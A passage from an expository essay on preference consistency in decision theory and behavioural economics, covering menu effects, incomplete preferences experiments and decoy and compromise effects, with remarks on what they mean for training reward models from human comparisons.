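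Defenders of menu independence reply that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of two. If taking one of two scores 2, taking nothing scores 1 and taking the last apple scores 0, the guest will take an apple when there are two and nothing when there is only one, so fixed scores reproduce both choices. Gustafsson used the same defence for the person who would feel cowardly staying at home instead of going mountaineering.

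Redescribing the outcomes can also remove cycles. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a guest who picks one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle, even though every menu has only two options. The cycle disappears if the description of each outcome includes what the host gets.

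Treating an option as a different outcome whenever its alternatives change can make any preferences seem consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor whose only aim is a high return, but who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences seem inconsistent, but the investor could claim that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Anyone could do this with any cycle, so transitivity would no longer rule out any preferences.

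Broome identified this problem in 1991 and proposed the rule that Gustafsson also uses, under which two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He also gave an equivalent rule that lets people describe outcomes in as much detail as they like but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless it is rational to prefer one. Taking the last apple seems to qualify as a separate outcome because it leaves none for anyone else. The investor's redescription fails because someone who cares only about returns has no reason to care which other shares were on offer.

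We have to judge which preferences are reasonable before testing them for consistency, and accepting this means accepting most of Sen's argument. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own way of redescribing options.

Broome's rule can also be hard to apply. Filipović changes the mountaineering example so that the person who stays at home would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to visit any. Whether this makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, and we can't settle that with the rule. If the feeling counts, it is hard to explain why the investor's hatred of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available shouldn't count.

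Some philosophers have tried to avoid making this judgment. Mamou describes a proposal by Dreier to ask people about choices they could never face, such as whether they would prefer "staying at home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. If they would, their own preferences justify the redescription. Mamou objects that someone could pass this test because of a preference unrelated to the cycle. He thinks decision theory assumes that a description includes everything the chooser cares about, and can't be used to check whether it does. Filipović suggests keeping the simpler descriptions and accepting that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. *Rational choice*, a philosophy manuscript, proposes a requirement that doesn't imply alpha or beta. If a person's choices in a series of decisions could lead to some outcome, they must have been willing to choose that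 outcome directly from all the possible outcomes of the series.

A reward function has to take account of what else is in the basket, whether we say that the value of taking an apple depends on the menu or that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of several. A serving robot can't learn to leave the last apple if its reward depends only on which fruit it takes. A standard reward model has a similar limitation because it scores one reply at a time. A vague reply may be acceptable from a chatbot that couldn't do any better, but evasive from one that could have given a clear, accurate answer to the same question. Calling these different outcomes doesn't help if the reward model is given the same text in both cases.

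### The cost of letting every menu matter

A designer could give each option a separate value on every menu. With n options, each one appears on 2^(n−1) menus, because each of the other n − 1 options can be present or absent. The designer therefore needs n·2^(n−1) numbers instead of n. That is 5,120 instead of 10 for ten options, and more than 10 million for 20 options. Some of these numbers are redundant, because adding the same amount to every option on a menu doesn't change the choice. Without the redundant numbers, ten options still need 4,097, compared with 9 for fixed scores.

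Worse, these numbers don't constrain each other, so a rater's choices from one menu provide no evidence about any other menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that it then becomes logically impossible to violate alpha. If "an apple from a basket of two" is an option in its own right, it appears on only one menu, so there is no choice from another menu to compare it with.

They suggest distinguishing between menus only when they differ in a relevant way. If all that matters is whether a fruit is the last of its kind, each kind of fruit has two versions, so ten kinds need 20 numbers. Alpha still rules out some behaviour, such as taking an apple from a tray of two apples and three pears but a pear from a tray of two apples and two pears. Neither fruit is the last of its kind on either tray, so this rule about manners can't explain the switch.

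Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that making these distinctions never creates a new violation of alpha. A designer who keeps adding features can therefore make the violations disappear without finding out what people care about. The designer has to choose the features on some other basis, such as knowledge of table manners.

Bossert and Suzumura treat manners as a constraint instead. The norm rules out taking the last apple, and one fixed ranking applies to the remaining options. The guest can then prefer an apple to nothing whether or not it is the last one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms when they want something badly enough. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, but would still leave the last pear. A constraint cannot represent this behaviour because it rules out taking the last fruit however much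 the person wants it. A designer could instead use a penalty for taking the last fruit, which a strong enough desire can outweigh.

### Intrinsic value plus the effects of other options

A more general method starts with a fixed value for each option and adds the effects of the other options on the menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build a neural network around this idea. They write the value of option j on a menu as

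value of j = v(j) + Σ v(j; k) + Σ v(j; k, l) + …,

where v(j) is the option's intrinsic value. The first sum adds the effect of each other option k, and the next adds the extra effect of each pair of other options, k and l. Further terms cover larger groups. If all the effects are zero, only the fixed score v(j) remains.

The apple example needs only one kind of effect, that of each apple on the value of the other. Suppose taking nothing is worth 0, each apple has an intrinsic value of −1, and each apple adds 2 to the value of the other. A single apple is then worth −1, so the guest leaves it. If there are two apples, each is worth 1, so the guest takes one. With three apples, each would be worth 3. If the guest cares only about not taking the last one, the designer needs to subtract 2 from each apple's value for the pair of other apples, bringing it back to 1.

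With ten options, fixed values and single-option effects require 100 numbers. Adding the effects of pairs raises the total to 460. Including every possible group raises it to 5,120 again, and the formula can then reproduce any pattern of choices. The formula is therefore useful only if the effects of larger groups are small enough to leave out, or if the designer can predict them from something simpler. Zhang and colleagues use a network whose number of layers limits the size of the groups it considers. The network can also use features such as price and travel time, so it can apply what it learns about one option to similar ones.

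Groups larger than pairs hardly mattered in a test on 3,157 choices of transport for shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, with up to eight options each. On the data used for fitting, a version of DeepHalo limited to single options and pairs had a loss of 1.5339, compared with 1.5331 for the version with all groups. On choices held back for testing, the average loss was 1.726 for fixed scores, 1.569 for a model with single-option effects and 1.526 for DeepHalo.

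These results don't show that the value of a bus ride depends on the other options, because people with different menus may also differ in other ways. If only car owners have driving on their menu, for instance, the menu effects could partly reflect differences between car owners and everyone else.

Choices also can't determine the intrinsic values without further assumptions, because only differences between options affect what people choose. In the apple example, the second apple might raise the value of taking an apple by 2 points, or it might lower the value of going without by 2 points, perhaps because refusing would now seem rude to the host. People would make the same choices from every menu in either case.

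A designer also can't use the formula to decide which effects belong in a reward. The designer of a serving robot would probably want it to leave the last apple, but might not want it to favour a dish just because someone has added a decoy, even if the two effects were equally large in the data.

### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu raised a different objection to Luce's ratio independence, the condition that the odds between two options are the same on every menu. His objection doesn't require anyone's values to change. It uses a choice between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. Suppose a listener chooses Debussy 60 per cent of the time against either recording, and doesn't care which conductor they hear. If all three are available, ratio independence implies that the listener chooses Debussy only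 43 per cent of the time, so adding the second recording makes Beethoven the more likely choice.

Transport researchers usually illustrate the problem with an example about buses, as Bierlaire does in his lecture slides *Nested logit models*. A car and a bus take equally long to reach work, and travel time is the only variable in the model, so it gives each a 1/2 probability of being chosen. If the model lists red and blue buses as separate options, it gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of 1/3 each, which implies that a third of the drivers switch to the bus because of its colour.

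A more plausible prediction is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Suppose half of commuters prefer driving to any bus, while the other half prefer any bus to driving and don't care about the colour. Everyone has a fixed ranking, so menu independence holds for each of them. But adding the blue bus raises the odds of choosing the car over the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates ratio independence.

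A single commuter's choices can produce the same pattern. In the noise model behind Bradley–Terry scores, each option's appeal varies randomly and independently of the others. But a commuter in the mood for a bus one morning will find both buses more appealing. A nested logit model accounts for this by grouping the buses, so they compete more closely with each other than with the car.

When offered only the car and one bus, or only the two buses, commuters split evenly. Equal Bradley–Terry scores fit all three pairwise results perfectly and pass the loop test, but they predict that 1/3 of commuters will choose the car when all three options are available. A developer who trains a reward model on pairs therefore can't assume that the same scores will predict choices from longer lists.

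Zhang and colleagues use an invented market for soft drinks to show how the effects of near-duplicate options can look like changes in value. Half of the customers want a cola and half want something else. Those who want a cola almost always choose Pepsi over Coke.

| Drinks available | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coke and 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% |
| Pepsi and 7-Up | 50% | – | 50% |
| Pepsi and Coke | 98% | 2% | – |
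| All three | 49% | 1% | 50% |

When Pepsi becomes available, the odds of choosing Coke over 7-Up fall from 1:1 to 1:50. DeepHalo represents this as Pepsi lowering the value of Coke relative to 7-Up. But we would expect the shares in the last row if nobody's opinion of any drink had changed and most cola drinkers preferred Pepsi to Coke.

A researcher needs stronger evidence than a change in the odds to show that value depends on the menu. One example is a person who, like Sen's guest, reverses their choice between two options that are on both menus. Market shares can sometimes provide such evidence too. If similar people face both menus and their rankings are fixed, a new option can only take customers from the existing ones. If an existing option gains customers instead, some people must have changed how they rank it.

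## Whether people lack a preference or only fail to report one

It is hard to tell from someone's choices whether their preferences are complete. A person who hesitates between two options, or picks one today and the other tomorrow, may have no ranking of them, may be indifferent, or may have a ranking that is hard to work out because the options are complicated. A reward function can represent indifference or a ranking that is hard to work out, but it can't represent the absence of a ranking.

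Forcing people to pick an option hides whether they lack a preference or only fail to report one, so economists have also let them do other things, such as say that they don't know, leave the choice to a coin, or pay to decide later. Some people also take these alternatives for reasons unrelated to lacking a preference, so what the results show depends heavily on how the experiments are designed.

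### Allowing people to say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked over 1,300 people to compare simple gambles. The payoffs depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't, while another paid $11 or $9. The main sample of 639 people made 50 comparisons in each of two formats. In the forced format, they had to rank one gamble above the other. In the other format, they could also answer that they ranked the gambles exactly the same or that they didn't know how they ranked them.

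It is difficult to reward people for honestly saying that they don't know. If the experimenter tosses a coin whenever someone gives that answer, people who like coin tosses have a reason to give it. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used each person's answers to estimate their tastes, and paid them according to the choice this estimate predicted in a question they were never asked. "Don't know" answers didn't count towards the estimate. People therefore had a reason to rank two gambles only if the ranking was a good guide to what they wanted.

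In the main sample, 39 per cent of people answered "don't know" at least once, but the answer made up only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times out of 50. People didn't seem to use it to mean that the gambles were equal. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and less than 1 per cent said they didn't know. Payoffs also differed more between gambles they couldn't rank than between gambles they called equal.

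Uncertainty about the odds explains little of this. Nearly half of the participants were unsure how likely a verb was, and 43 per cent of them answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who felt sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact odds, 37 per cent still answered "don't know" at least once. They conclude that people were mainly unsure of their own attitude to risk.

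Nielsen and Rigotti then recruited 200 more people and hid some of the payments behind symbols and arithmetic. This time, 76 per cent answered "don't know" at least once. In one comparison, both gambles paid $5 if the word wasn't a verb. If it was, the first paid 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) dollars and the second paid 8 − y + 3x − (2 × 3). Participants knew only that x and y were amounts between $0 and $20, and about half of them said they didn't know which gamble they ranked higher. The actual values were x = 2 and y = 5, which made these payments $4 and $3, so anyone who prefers more money to less would have preferred the first gamble if they had known the values.

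People use the answer when they can't work out which option is better, which is reassuring about the method. But the increase to 76 per cent is weak evidence that people lack preferences between complicated options, because they could equally have complete preferences but lack information. Nielsen and Rigotti treat the 39 per cent as a lower bound, since they expect preferences to be less complete in more complex settings.

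### What happens when the same people have to choose

Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Transitivity failed in 4.0 per cent of the tests that Nielsen and Rigotti could make with forced choices, compared with 1.7 per cent for strict rankings in the format that let people call a pair equal or unrankable. Counting violations that involve "exactly the same" answers raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent. Of the violations under forced choice, 29 per cent involved a pair that the same person had called equal or unrankable in the other format.

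People also contradicted themselves between the two formats. When they had ranked one gamble strictly above another and were then forced to choose between them, they chose the lower-ranked one 14 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of people did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many of these people had incomplete preferences without realising it.

The 95 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because each person strictly ranked about 45 pairs. If people had complete rankings but gave the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of them would still reverse at least once in 45 pairs (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). Better evidence is that the pairs some participants couldn't rank were also the ones others tended to reverse, with a correlation of about 0.8. But this could also happen with complete preferences, if people find it hard to rank gambles that are close in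 value.

Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish hidden incompleteness from random variation. They also think some people may have rules of thumb that let them rank gambles they would otherwise find incomparable.

Nielsen and Rigotti recommend letting people say when they can't rank options, because many people report that they sometimes can't, and their other answers are more coherent when they can say so. But people rarely need to say this in simple choices about money, so Nielsen and Rigotti also think that forced choices in such experiments approximate people's tastes fairly well. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the second gives a developer little reason to trust forced choices when raters compare long answers to medical questions.

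### Leaving the choice to a coin

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) used a version of the small-improvement argument. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. They knew the ratio of colours only in urn A, where their chance of winning changed in steps of 5 percentage points over 21 questions. In each question they could choose urn A, urn B or "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random draw.

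Someone who can always rank the urns should choose the random draw at most once, because if a 40 per cent chance of winning from urn A is exactly as good as urn B, a 45 per cent chance must be better. Yet 48 per cent of participants chose the random draw more than once, usually in consecutive questions. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a guaranteed €7.50 for a different group, 90 per cent chose the random draw at most once. If people had just been careless about small differences, this group should have chosen it repeatedly too.

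The samples were small. Cettolin and Riedl analysed only 35 of the 55 people in the first group, after excluding those who had made an obviously bad choice in the first or last question. But the pattern recurred in another group, for whom urn B paid €20. As one would expect, that group used the random draw at higher chances of winning from urn A than the first group did.

Some people may prefer a random draw even if they can rank the urns, because it spreads the risk between known and unknown odds. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl report a further experiment designed to identify these people, who should be willing to pay a little for the draw. Of the people who had repeatedly chosen the draw, about half behaved as if they couldn't rank the urns, and about a third as if they wanted the draw for its own sake. The behaviour of the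 rest fitted both explanations.

This is good evidence that some people can't rank certain gambles, but it doesn't show that they can't rank outcomes. The only outcomes were €15 and nothing, and everyone knows which is better. If the experimenters had opened urn B and counted the balls, the difficulty would have gone away. When a person can't choose between a career in law and one in music, there may be no such fact to discover.

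### Paying to decide later

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tell this story in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) to introduce two experiments with headsets. They showed students every menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose a headset from each menu. The other could instead answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if the computer later selected that menu for a prize.

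In the second group, 35 per cent of students deferred at least once, and those who did deferred on nearly half of the menus. Of the students who could defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves when they did choose, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose.

Part of this difference arises because students who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test. The corrected figures are 61 and 57 per cent, so most of the difference disappears.

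A questionnaire about indecisiveness provides better evidence that forcing a choice affects consistency. Among the most indecisive third of students, 78 per cent were fully consistent when they could defer and 47 per cent when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72 and 70 per cent. These comparisons don't correct for the number of choices, but forcing a choice seems to have little effect on the consistency of students who seldom find decisions difficult.

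Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested a model in which people have incomplete preferences and choose only when one option is better than all the others. It fit 81 per cent of the students who deferred better than a model with a complete ranking did. This test was fairly easy to pass because people in the complete-ranking model never defer, so every deferral counts as an error. A model that combined a complete ranking with a dislike of difficult decisions might have fit as well.

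People can defer for other reasons. In the first experiment, 58 students in the group that could defer did so even on a menu with only one headset, where there was nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these students from the analysis, but they could not identify similar people in the second experiment because it had no single-headset menus. Changing an earlier choice also cost £4 or £6, which gave people a reason to wait if they thought they might change their minds.

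People may simply like to keep their options open, as *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues from an experiment on disclosing personal data. At first, 22 per cent of participants preferred to decide later. When deciding early became slightly less attractive, the share rose to 61 per cent. When waiting became less attractive instead, it fell only to 14 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Still, someone with complete preferences may want to wait if they expect to learn something useful. This probably isn't the main explanation for the headset results, because students deferred about as often in the second experiment, where waiting gave them no new information.

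### Indifference and practice

Some apparent inconsistency is just indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 participants choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. A computer later selected one of the menus. Participants who had chosen everything on it received one of the options at random. Those who had chosen only some could pick their prize from among those, but switching to another option cost £1.20. People who preferred some of the cards to others therefore had a reason not to choose them all.

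The choices of 72 per cent of participants came reasonably close to a complete ranking, meaning that at most 15 of their 50 choices contradicted it. Of the rankings for that 72 per cent, 83 per cent contained at least one tie. A researcher who had made participants pick a single option might have mistaken these ties for changes of mind. However, only 4 per cent of participants fitted a complete ranking perfectly.

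The method also doesn't distinguish a tie from a missing ranking. A person who finds two gift cards incomparable can choose both as readily as someone who finds them equally good. Gerasimou found that participants who chose more options on average were less consistent, and suggests that some of them may have lacked clear preferences. Adding a pound to one of the cards would have helped identify these people, because a small improvement breaks a tie but may leave someone who can't compare the cards still unable to rank them.

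If people have rankings but struggle to identify them, they should improve with practice. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of gambles five times, with no feedback. Participants could defer a choice, but this cost them 50p or 50 cents if the computer selected that choice for payment.

| Share of participants who | First round | Last round |
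|---|---|---|
| made choices that fit one strict ranking | 34% | 57.5% |
| violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| violated condition alpha | 62% | 33% |
| deferred at least once | 16% | 15% |

The first three rows support the idea that people gradually find their preferences, or at least settle on a consistent way of choosing, but the last row doesn't. Dohmen and Gerasimou interpret the stable rate of deferral using a distinction from Amartya Sen. Incompleteness is tentative if more thought or information would produce a ranking, and assertive if the person maintains that the options can't be ranked. Dohmen and Gerasimou think the people who kept paying to avoid a choice may have been asserting that the options couldn't be ranked.

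The individual menus suggest that many of the deferrals instead happened because awkward probabilities made the gambles hard to compare. One menu accounted for 192 deferrals, far more than any other. It offered two gambles with probabilities such as a 22.5 per cent chance of €20 and a 15 per cent chance of €10. People deferred only 59 times on another pair that was the same except that every chance of winning was twice as high. Under lottery independence, anyone who can rank one pair should rank the other in the same way.

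Twenty people deferred all five times on the halved pair, but only two did so on the original pair. At least 18 of the 20 therefore chose between the original gambles at least once. They may have chosen arbitrarily, or their preferences may violate lottery independence, but a simpler explanation, which Dohmen and Gerasimou also mention, is that the halved gambles were harder to evaluate and worth less effort.

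People may also depart from the standard theory in ways other than leaving options unranked. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports violations of completeness and of transitivity in the same set of choices under uncertainty. The usual models allow one or the other, but not both. A multi-utility representation, for example, allows unranked pairs but not cycles of strict preference.

### Choosing and pricing

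Changing how a question is asked can reverse people's stated preferences in a predictable direction. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described the best-known case in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a high chance of a modest prize and another offers a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but ask for a higher price to sell the riskier one. If both answers expressed the same ranking, people would ask for more to sell the bet they chose.

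Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, discuss a similar reversal in choices about a polluted beach. One programme would clean the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When people chose between them directly, 48 per cent picked the complete clean-up. Another group saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Someone who says the partial clean-up would be equally good at $400,000, for instance, must prefer it at $250,000. By this method, only 12 per cent favoured the complete clean-up.

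Random mistakes can't easily explain such a large difference. The psychologists who ran the study think people give more weight to the most prominent consideration, in this case pollution, when they choose than when they fill in a number. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that preferences are incomplete. They count something as a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and when irrelevant details change, and many people's answers don't meet that standard.

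Their definition assumes part of the answer. Someone could have a stable ranking of the two programmes and still misreport it because one of the questions distracts them from the cost. To show that no ranking exists, a researcher would need to explain why neither answer should count as correct. A developer has the same practical problem either way. A reward model trained on direct choices would score clean beaches higher than one trained on the prices people give, and neither dataset shows which model is right.

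### From money to moral choices

In moral choices, people may also refuse to compare options because others would think less of them for considering the trade. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues published a study in which people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending $1 million on a child's transplant and spending it on the hospital's other needs. People thought less of the administrator if he deliberated at length, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for deliberating.

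Tetlock calls a choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off, because people feel that even considering it is wrong. Those who refuse to consider it may still clearly rank the child above the money. A person who agonises over the two children may be doing so because they think a decent person should. Reports of moral indecision therefore need more careful interpretation than "don't know" answers about $9 and $11.

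Other evidence suggests that people can make moral trade-offs coherently. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a wartime dilemma in which sacrificing some civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Unlike the usual trolley problems, the dilemma allowed compromises, and they varied how many deaths it took to save each life. People's judgments changed with this number and largely satisfied the consistency conditions for a single ranking.

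This counts against the view that moral conflict always leaves people without a ranking. But Guzmán and colleagues theorize that the mind constructs a temporary ranking for each situation. If so, consistency within one dilemma doesn't show that the person had the ranking beforehand, or would construct the same one if the dilemma were described differently. Both sides of this dilemma also involve numbers of lives, which are easier to weigh against each other than, say, political freedom and material security.

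Decisions about organ transplants involve different kinds of considerations. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses an interview in which a participant had to choose which of two patients would get a kidney. One would live for 10 more years and had one dependent, and the other would live for 20 more years and had none. Someone who picks one of these patients may be certain, indifferent or torn between two principles.

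The difference would matter to a hospital that used such answers to write its rules. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* points out that indifference shows where a rule could change without anyone objecting, while conflict shows where the decision is morally difficult. If people are indifferent between the two patients, the hospital can reasonably give the kidney to whoever has waited longer, but if they are torn, a few extra weeks of waiting won't settle the choice for them.

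Language models seldom hesitate in this way. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models asked to choose between two patients typically picked one. The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin, as Duncan McElfresh and colleagues had done with human participants in 2021. They also tried replacing the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These statements distinguish between reasons for not choosing, which a coin flip does not. A model's readiness to name a patient is no better evidence of an underlying ranking than a person's forced choice.

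### How to tell the explanations apart

If a slightly longer life expectancy for one of the kidney patients doesn't settle the choice, the person choosing was not indifferent between them. That person may have no ranking, or may have one they haven't yet found.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring how much one option must improve before people can choose, and whether that amount falls as people learn and think more. Suppose a participant can't choose between the patient with a dependent, who would live 10 more years, and any patient without dependents who would live between 14 and 26 more years. The researchers then provide whatever facts the participant asks for and repeat the questions over several weeks. They also vary how they describe the patients to different participants.

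If people have rankings that are hard to find, the undecided range should shrink towards a single figure, such as 19 years, and that figure should depend little on how the researchers described the patients. If people have no such rankings, the range should stay wide, or they should settle on figures that depend on the description they saw. Cettolin and Riedl varied the size of the improvement but didn't give people time to learn, while Dohmen and Gerasimou gave people practice but left the gambles unchanged. An experiment that did both, with outcomes as different as those in the kidney example, would provide much stronger evidence than another count of how often people say they don't know.

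## Whether added options change what people choose

Menu independence is easier to test than completeness. Researchers offer two options to one group of people, offer the same two plus a third to a similar group, and compare the choices. If everyone chose from a fixed ranking, adding an option would never raise the share of people who choose an existing one. This condition is called regularity, and researchers look for violations of it.

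Regularity is a weaker condition than ratio independence. Choices based on fixed rankings can violate ratio independence, as the red and blue bus example showed, so an experiment that finds violations of regularity is much stronger evidence against fixed scores than one that finds only violations of ratio independence.

### Similarity, attraction and compromise

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky described the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) explains his model, elimination by aspects. The chooser picks a feature at random, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked.

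Suppose someone is choosing between a flat with a garden and a central flat with a balcony. The garden has an importance of 4, the central location 5 and the balcony 1, so the chooser takes the central flat 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose a second central flat becomes available, with a new kitchen, also of importance 1, instead of a balcony. The total importance is now 11, so the garden flat has a 4/11 chance of being chosen, or 36 per cent. The two central flats split the rest, with 32 per cent each. The garden flat is now the most likely choice, although it was the less likely one before.

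No option gained share, so regularity holds. People each with a fixed ranking could produce the same percentages, so although the similarity effect breaks ratio independence, it doesn't show that anyone's ranking depends on the menu.

In the attraction effect, adding an option changes which of the original options people choose. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers each, such as the price and quality of beer. They then added a decoy that was clearly worse than one product, the target, but not clearly worse than its competitor. The table shows their beers and the average gain for the target across the products they tested.

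| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality out of 100 | Target's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 | |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 | |
| Decoy of lower quality | $1.80 | 40 or 30 | 13 points |
| Decoy with a higher price | $2.20 | 50 | 4 points |
| Decoy worse on both | $2.20 | 40 | 8 points |

Almost nobody chose the decoys, but they raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The target's share was larger than on the two-option menu in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share, for example, rose from 44 to 66 per cent. These increases violate regularity, and therefore also ratio independence and menu independence.

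The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Excluding the few cases in which someone had picked a decoy, they switched between target and competitor in 109 of 541 choices. In 69 of these they had chosen the target when the decoy was present, and in 40 the competitor. If the decoy had no effect, we would expect about 55 of each. Students therefore switched about a fifth of the time, and the decoy explains only a small part of that. Huber and colleagues suspect that some students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

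The earlier replies A, A+ and B form a menu of this kind, with A+ as the target, B as the competitor and A as the decoy. If people choose between replies as they choose between beers, adding A to the menu should make them more likely to choose A+ over B.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted and found the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it falls between the others. In his cleanest test, students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery that they could not have. In one group, this was a 10-hour battery that never corroded, and 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery. In the other group, it was a 16-hour battery with a 6 per cent chance of corrosion, and only 40 per cent chose the 12-hour battery.

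Across five products and 372 students, options were on average 17.5 points more popular when they were in the middle. The battery result violates menu independence as well as ratio independence, because a fixed ranking of the two available batteries cannot depend on a third that nobody can buy. Students might have learned something from the unavailable battery about what batteries are normally like, but they could already see the full range of values on the market.

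### Numbers, pictures and films

These experiments describe options artificially. Frederick, Lee and Baskin point out in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that a shopper doesn't usually choose between a television with a picture quality of 7.3 for $390 and one with 8.8 for $610. They knew of only five studies that had found an attraction effect with less artificial descriptions. In their own experiments, the effect usually vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. It also vanished when they replaced a television's quality rating with pictures of varying haziness. Yang and Lynn (2014) also had trouble finding the effect with pictures and with realistic descriptions.

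Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect needs certain conditions. For example, people have to notice that the decoy is worse than the target, and they must not already strongly prefer one of the options. This is a fair defence of the original finding, since a decoy can hardly work if nobody notices that it is worse. But needing these conditions also means that the effect may be rare outside the laboratory. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) found no attraction effect in choices between films.

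Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) reviewed the evidence on all three effects in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*. They report a consensus that the effects are robust when options come with clear numerical attributes. Researchers have found a decoy effect at an online diamond retailer, where buyers can compare stones by price and grade. The attraction and compromise effects are much less reliable when people have to judge the attributes for themselves.

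In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues (2013) tested whether the three effects also occur outside preferences, in tasks that have a right answer, such as judging size. The usual task is to pick the largest of several rectangles, with height and width in place of price and quality. People show an attraction effect when the rectangles are close together in a horizontal row, but the effect reverses when the rectangles form a triangle. Spektor and colleagues also report that none of the studies using this task found a significant compromise effect.

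Layout also changes these effects when products are compared in a table of numbers, even if the information is identical. When each product has its own row, people show the attraction and compromise effects, and the similarity effect reverses. Giving each product its own column instead restores the similarity effect, reverses the compromise effect and nearly eliminates the attraction effect.

Attraction and compromise effects grow when people have more time to choose. In eight experiments that let people decide at their own pace, the fastest choices showed a reversed attraction effect and the slower ones showed the usual effect. A developer who pays raters to take longer may therefore get better judgments of each reply, but those judgments may also depend more on the other replies shown.

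Spektor and colleagues suggest that a decoy's effect depends on how precisely people perceive the options. Someone with only a rough impression of the decoy can tell that it resembles the target but not that it is worse, so the decoy draws choices away from the target as any similar option would. Someone with a more precise impression notices that the target is better than the decoy and becomes more likely to choose the target. This explanation fits the results on time and on pictures fairly well, but they proposed it after seeing those results, and it still needs to be tested separately.

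Despite the dispute, *50 Years of Context Effects* (Evangelidis, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) still describes the evidence that menus sway consumers as extensive. But the effects can disappear or reverse when someone rearranges the screen, so a developer couldn't correct for them just by subtracting nine points from every target.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Whether a developer should correct for these effects depends on what causes them. Simonson thinks people who are unsure of their preferences look for a reason to choose, and a decoy gives them one. The target is clearly better than the decoy, even if it's debatable whether a cheap beer is better than a good one. A middle option is a safe choice when other people's tastes are unknown.

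To test this, Simonson told half the students that their choices would be confidential and the other half that the class would evaluate their decisions. In the confidential group, 67 per cent chose a $2.80 beer when the decoy was worse than that beer, and 57 per cent chose it when the decoy was worse than its cheaper rival. Among students who expected an evaluation, the figures were 87 and 53 per cent. Across the beers and cars, expecting an evaluation increased the decoy effect by 17 points on average. It made little difference to the compromise effect in the main study, so the explanation fits the decoy effect better than the compromise effect.

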